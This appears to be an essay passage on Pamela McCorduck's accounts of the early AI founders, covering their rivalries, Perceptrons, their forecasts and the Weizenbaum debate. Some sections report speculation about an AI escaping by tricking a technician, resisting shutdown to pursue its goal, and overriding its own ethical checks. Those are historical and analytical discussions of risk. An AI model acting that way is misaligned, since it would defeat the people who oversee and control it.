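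This also complicates the nicknames "neats" and "scruffies," which McCorduck explained as "the mathematical versus the nonmathematical." McCarthy was certainly a neat, and people usually count Minsky among the scruffies. Minsky objected to logic as a model of common sense, but he was a trained mathematician, and he wrote in 1983 that the MIT group always wanted its work to have the soundest mathematical foundations possible.

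### Theories and working programs

McCorduck was amused by the complaint from Pittsburgh that McCarthy and Minsky were not "responsible." She wrote in her journal that McCarthy's sense of play exasperated his colleagues but delighted her, adding, "I say, viva John!"

Newell and Simon's scientific complaint was more serious. They grumbled that Minsky produced theories without the experiments that could prove or disprove them. McCorduck called this a "friendly but persistent difference."

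*The Society of Mind* shows what they meant. The theory grew partly out of the MIT group's attempts to make a mechanical arm stack children's blocks. Minsky imagined an agent called Builder, which makes towers by switching on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Those agents rely on still simpler ones, and none of them understands what a tower is. This is a plausible account of how intelligence could come from unintelligent parts, but Minsky did not write a program that showed a whole mind working this way, and it is hard to say what experiment would have proved him wrong.

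In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky replaced "agents" with "resources" because readers had been picturing little people in the brain. He argued that an emotional state is a way of thinking, which the brain enters by turning some resources on and others off. Several researchers told McCorduck that he might be right, but asked where the programs were. As a partial answer, she pointed to Rosalind Picard, Minsky's colleague at MIT, who had helped develop software that recognized emotions in people's faces. That work was useful, but it hardly tests Minsky's theory, because a program can recognize an angry face without using anger to think.

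Minsky had his own complaint about Newell and Simon. In *The fathers of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he admitted to "a little rivalry" and said their research was better at first because they were better at getting programs to work. He thought they went wrong when they tried to prove that people solved problems the same way as the programs. People did use roughly the same kind of search, but the details did not match, and he said that "you can prove anything like that if you design the thing right." Each side therefore accused the other of lacking proper evidence, though Newell and Simon at least had recordings and programs that others could compare.

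The two camps were closer than this suggests. Minsky told McCorduck in October 1974 that both sides were pretending about their interest in human thought. He explained that his side had feigned indifference because studying people wouldn't help much in finding a general theory of intelligence. In her memoir she remembered him laughing that Carnegie Mellon and MIT had only seemed to go different ways, and the transcript supports her memory here. She also wrote that Minsky gradually came back to human intelligence in his later books, but he may never have gone far from it. His thesis was about nerve cells, and by his own account he was working on how brains might function when he and McCarthy started the laboratory.

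### *Perceptrons*

McCorduck was least consistent about *Perceptrons*. In her chapter on the MIT group, she wrote that people later saw the book as a forerunner of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. But in her chapter on Newell, she wrote that neural networks were "presumed dead" after Minsky and Papert seemed to have said all there was to say about them.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights when it makes a mistake. But some things it can never learn, such as to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must be above the threshold, because either input alone must switch the perceptron on. The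 sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind, including some on whether a perceptron can detect that a figure is all in one piece.

A layer of units between the inputs and the output removes the problem with two inputs. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could help, but they guessed that studying such networks would prove "sterile," though they called this an important question to settle. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train such networks. This method works backward from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights. Neural networks with many layers dominate artificial intelligence in 2026, so Minsky and Papert's guess was badly wrong.

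*Perceptrons* is therefore a precursor of deep learning only in a weak sense. It showed what a single layer could not do, but it also discouraged people from trying more layers. Minsky half admitted this when he joked to McCorduck that he and Papert hadn't left enough easy problems for graduate students.

McCorduck's affection for her subjects may explain why she never reconciled the kinder verdict in the chapter about Minsky with the harsher one in the chapter about Newell. She wrote that she did not use the word "genius" lightly, but she applied it to all four founders. Her access to them still justified a good deal of partiality, because without it there would be no tape of Minsky talking about pretending and no record of the afternoon with the dummy. She also included Newell and Simon's complaint about untested theories in Minsky's chapter, where a more protective friend would have left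 it out.

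## What she reported about machines surpassing people

### Two old attitudes

McCorduck began *Machines Who Think* with centuries of stories about artificial minds, in which she found two attitudes. She called one Hellenic, because Homer's gods were glad to have their robots. In the *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the lame god of the forge, has attendants who help him work and golden tripods that serve food and wine at banquets. She called the other Hebraic, after the commandment against graven images. On this view, imitating a human being is wicked, and the creature usually runs amok, like the golem of Prague or Frankenstein's monster. McCorduck had borrowed both terms from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, which she read as a freshman, but for years she forgot where they came from. Feigenbaum thought this part of the book was baloney when it came out, but ten years later he told her he saw what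 she was getting at.

McCorduck's own attitude was Hellenic, and she wrote that she shared the researchers' optimism. But she didn't think the founders were acting out a myth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said that Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thought, that Minsky thought it was "a really cool thing to do," and that McCarthy expected the technology to benefit people greatly.

Her scheme works better for stories than for arguments, though even *Frankenstein* does not quite fit it. As McCorduck told Fridman, the creature wants love and becomes a monster only after his maker runs away from him, so the novel condemns Frankenstein more for abandoning the creature than for making him. The scheme also allows only two attitudes, which makes it easy to mistake a practical worry for religious dread. Someone might fear, without any religious reason, that machines will outthink and replace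 us, that people will misuse them, or that a machine will pursue a goal nobody should have given it. McCorduck partly recognized this, since she told Fridman that artificial intelligence would have downsides but "blasphemy is not one of them."

### McCarthy on timing and motives

McCorduck remembered McCarthy's caution that artificial intelligence "might arrive in four or four hundred years." Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, heard a fuller version from him at a convention in Austin, Texas. McCarthy said that progress had been slower than he had hoped, though perhaps no slower than he had expected. The field might need only "one Einstein," and somebody could have a brilliant idea any day. But he thought it was probably more like genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. He gave such a wide range because he did not know which kind of problem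 he was working on. The range was more honest than a single date, but also much harder to prove wrong.

He told McCorduck several times about what he called the literary problem. Stories need a hero and a villain, and any machine in them is usually the villain, so people expect real machines to behave the same way. She agreed, and gave the example of *R.U.R.*, a Czech play in which robots try to overthrow humanity. But this is a weak argument for optimism, because it explains why people might fear harmless machines without showing that real machines will be harmless.

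McCarthy made a better argument in April 1976 to the science fiction writer David Gerrold, who had written a novel about an intelligent computer called HARLIE. McCarthy said that human motives are closely connected with our evolution from animals, so a program would have them only if somebody deliberately put them in. He opposed giving computers emotions that might entitle them to rights. He thought they should not mind being turned off, or anything else except harming humans.

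McCarthy also considered how HARLIE might get out. He thought programmers could make its connections tamper-proof, as long as the computer room was physically secure. He found it more plausible that HARLIE would bribe or trick a technician into connecting it to the telephone network, perhaps by writing the man's love letters for him. McCarthy is more careful here than in McCorduck's anecdotes, where he has a technological answer to every objection.

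However, a machine with any goal may work out that it can't achieve the goal while it is off, so it could resist being turned off even without an animal's fear of death. Designers would then have to work hard to make it indifferent, as McCarthy wanted.

### Minsky and the *Life* article

Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, introduced readers of *Life* magazine to Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from McCarthy's laboratory. (Darrach spelled the name without the "e.") When told to push a block off a platform, the robot found the platform, pushed a ramp against it, rolled up the ramp and knocked the block off.

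Darrach then quoted Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would start to educate itself, reach the level of a genius within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought this was too soon, and commonly suggested fifteen years.

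Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. McCorduck was probably referring to this article when she wrote in her table of contents that Shakey rolled into "the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "some scurrilous publicity." Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald," and he wrote of getting gooseflesh when he realized the robot was thinking the same thing he was. But Minsky made bold forecasts elsewhere too. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as saying in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That is much longer than eight years, so Darrach may have misreported the date but conveyed Minsky's confidence accurately.

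According to Darrach's article, Minsky said that machines could not be counted on to consider our interests unless we made sure they did, and that this would not be easy. Programmers could have a computer check whether its decisions were good for people. But a computer that could write its own programs might, without any malice, write one that overrode the check. If a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defenses ever put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, it could destroy society. Minsky and Papert believed that people had to solve this problem before putting computers in charge of such systems. Darrach gives much of the argument in his own words, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from him.

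Darrach did quote Minsky directly on why people could not just unplug the machine. Minsky said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. This differs from the problem McCarthy raised with Gerrold, because people might depend on a machine too much to dare turn it off even if the machine did not mind.

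Darrach also quoted Minsky as saying that, if we were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets." American Heritage has Minsky saying that within ten years they wouldn't even do that. McCorduck told a similar story about Edward Fredkin, the MIT computer scientist who had paid for her research. Fredkin expected mature machines to find people dull, and thought they might keep us as pets. He was talking about boredom, whereas the remark in *Life* was about control. Both men worked at MIT, so one may have picked up the joke from the other, but Fredkin's remark is not evidence of what Minsky believed.

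Minsky (1982) was more careful in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He argued that nobody yet knew the limits of computers and that our ideas about the human mind were just as primitive, so it was foolish to declare that machines could never think. One of his examples was STUDENT, a 1965 program that solved algebra problems written in English. Given a problem about the ages of Bill's father and Bill's father's uncle, it only noticed that the two phrases were similar and treated the ages as numbers to put into equations, without trying to work out what an uncle was. This could be described as using tricks to avoid understanding the words, but Minsky asked whether what we call meaning might itself be a clever bag of tricks. A person who understands "three" can count three objects or match them against another set of three, and can switch methods when one fails. STUDENT had far fewer tricks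 and fewer connections between them.

Minsky also suggested that a genius might be somebody who, as a child, happened to get interested in learning better. Each improvement would make the next one easier, so the child's learning could grow exponentially. This idea is much like the self-educating machine in *Life*, but without a predicted date. He now stressed that machines would have to do ordinary, sensible things before they could do wonders, and that most people thought the field was much further along than it was. In a conversation that Ireson-Paine quotes, Minsky said it would take "between 100 and 500 years" for machines to match and then surpass human intelligence.

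### Simon's forecasts

McCorduck wrote in a note in her memoir that the scientists were usually careful about dates. She gave McCarthy as her example and Simon as the exception. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music of real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work that people could do. McCorduck wrote that this had not happened in twenty years or even in fifty.

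McCorduck does not seem to have favored Simon. If she was lenient with anyone, it was Minsky, whom she left out of the note even though his 1967 forecast was not much more cautious than Simon's.

Simon's predictions were much too early, but he was right about some of what machines would eventually do. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year earlier, a program at Argonne National Laboratory had proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But neither program had any common sense, and Minsky had expected machines to master ordinary things first.

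### Weizenbaum's objection

At Stanford in 1965, McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try a program called Doctor that imitated a psychotherapist. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but when it asked about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and the graduate students tried not to stare. She found this uncanny and thought about it for the rest of her life, but she "never thought it was wicked."

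Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the best-known program of this kind, argued instead in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should never give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. McCarthy wrote a hostile review, and Weizenbaum replied that April in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976).

They did not disagree about how intelligent machines could become. Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on a machine's intelligence. But he thought a computer would learn from experiences so unlike a person's that its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs.

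According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy answered that if a task should not be done, computers should not do it either. But if psychotherapy was worth doing and a machine could cure people, McCarthy saw no objection. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. A surgeon, he argued, must treat the patient as an object while cutting, but should still remember inwardly that the patient is a whole person, and must never lead patients to see themselves as objects. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would lead them to see themselves that way.

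McCarthy was right to ask what the harm was, but Weizenbaum gave him a serious answer. That answer depends partly on how patients react, and McCorduck cited some evidence against it. People were more candid with computers about ordinary medical questions because they felt that human doctors judged them. These patients do not seem to have felt diminished by the computer, though the finding doesn't show that a machine could cure anyone.

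Much of the exchange was less edifying. McCarthy put the book down to "new left" ideology, an odd charge from a man who ten years earlier had asked McCorduck to sign a pledge to shelter deserters. Weizenbaum compared the label to calling people "pinko" or "commie." They also argued about speech recognition. Weizenbaum had written that its main sponsor saw it as a long step toward an automated battlefield, and that the government would use it for snooping. McCarthy accused him of claiming that the Defense Department was paying for the research to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied saying this but stood by his fear. He cited a 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable and telex messages leaving the country and sorted them by computer. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because it lacked the technology.

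McCarthy's view of machine motives doesn't help with this problem, because someone can use a speech recognizer to eavesdrop even if the machine has no motives.

McCorduck reviewed Weizenbaum's book, and the responses to it, in a chapter that asked whether anyone could or should create artificial intelligence. She firmly favored going ahead. In 1984, Christianity Today's *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* called her the "head cheerleader" and credited Weizenbaum with at least raising some crucial questions. Twenty years later, in answers to common questions about her book, McCorduck wrote that we should not say no to intelligent machines and that she didn't think we could. She compared them to libraries and encyclopedias, which people built because nobody can keep everything worth knowing in one head.

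This does not really answer Weizenbaum, who wanted to keep machines out of certain jobs. A society can have excellent libraries and still insist on human judges. McCorduck came closer to his concerns in her memoir, where she admitted she found emotion-reading robots "creepy." But she distrusted her reaction, and wondered whether such a robot might teach people to understand one another's feelings.

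### How her views changed

In the 1970s McCorduck was unsure whether the research would succeed, but she had no doubt that success would be good. She later recalled thinking that pursuing more intelligence was like pursuing more virtue. In her journal for November 1974, she recorded what she called Simon's referendum. If computers shared human values, were less prone to human frailty, and could preserve those values better than we can, should we vote to let them replace us? She did not reject the idea out of hand, which astonished Simon, who had once nearly been thrown out of a dinner party at Yale for raising it. By 2019 she had noticed how much the question took for granted. She wrote that human values were elastic and that the machines might have values of their own.

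In 2004 McCorduck called the dangerous scenarios "entirely plausible" but thought the benefits were worth the risk. Her examples included robots that would help old people stay in their homes and tiny sensors that looked for terrorists at the Super Bowl. She recognized that surveillance threatened privacy, and wanted the public to debate the trade-off. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event* (2015), she argued that people build thinking machines because they want to save themselves as a species, after unsuccessfully asking many gods to do it. She wrote that "we could fail" and pointed to a hundred-year study of the field's effects, based at Stanford, as a sign that experts were taking the perils seriously.

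In the memoir, McCorduck went further and blamed herself for failing to see that artificial intelligence was a human endeavor and would bring human flaws with it, a failure she could not explain. She now wrote about algorithms that reinforce the bigotry in their data, companies that profit from tracking what people buy and where they travel, and bots that spread lies on social media. She also reported that Rosalind Picard had helped develop emotion-reading software with medical uses in mind, but most of the customers were market researchers, and Picard stepped away from the company.

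Most of these are cases of people using machines badly, which Weizenbaum had warned about in 1976. The founders seem to have said more about the machines themselves. Simon asked whether machines should replace us. McCarthy thought about what machines should want, and so did Minsky, if Darrach's account is accurate. Minsky also told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that this was "very dangerous country," but it isn't clear whether he was worried about what the generals would do or what the computers would do.

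McCorduck worried much less about machines outthinking people. In 2019 she still looked forward to "having other, smarter minds around," which she had always had in the form of other people. She expected humans to survive, though possibly not as the dominant species. She came closest to discussing the danger of a machine with the wrong goals when she wrote about the Logic Theorist. She thought artificial intelligence would "always produce unintended consequences" because a program can search much further than the people who wrote it and find things they never imagined. In 1956 the consequence was a shorter proof of Theorem 2.85, but a program that searched as widely for ways to run an economy might find something much less welcome.
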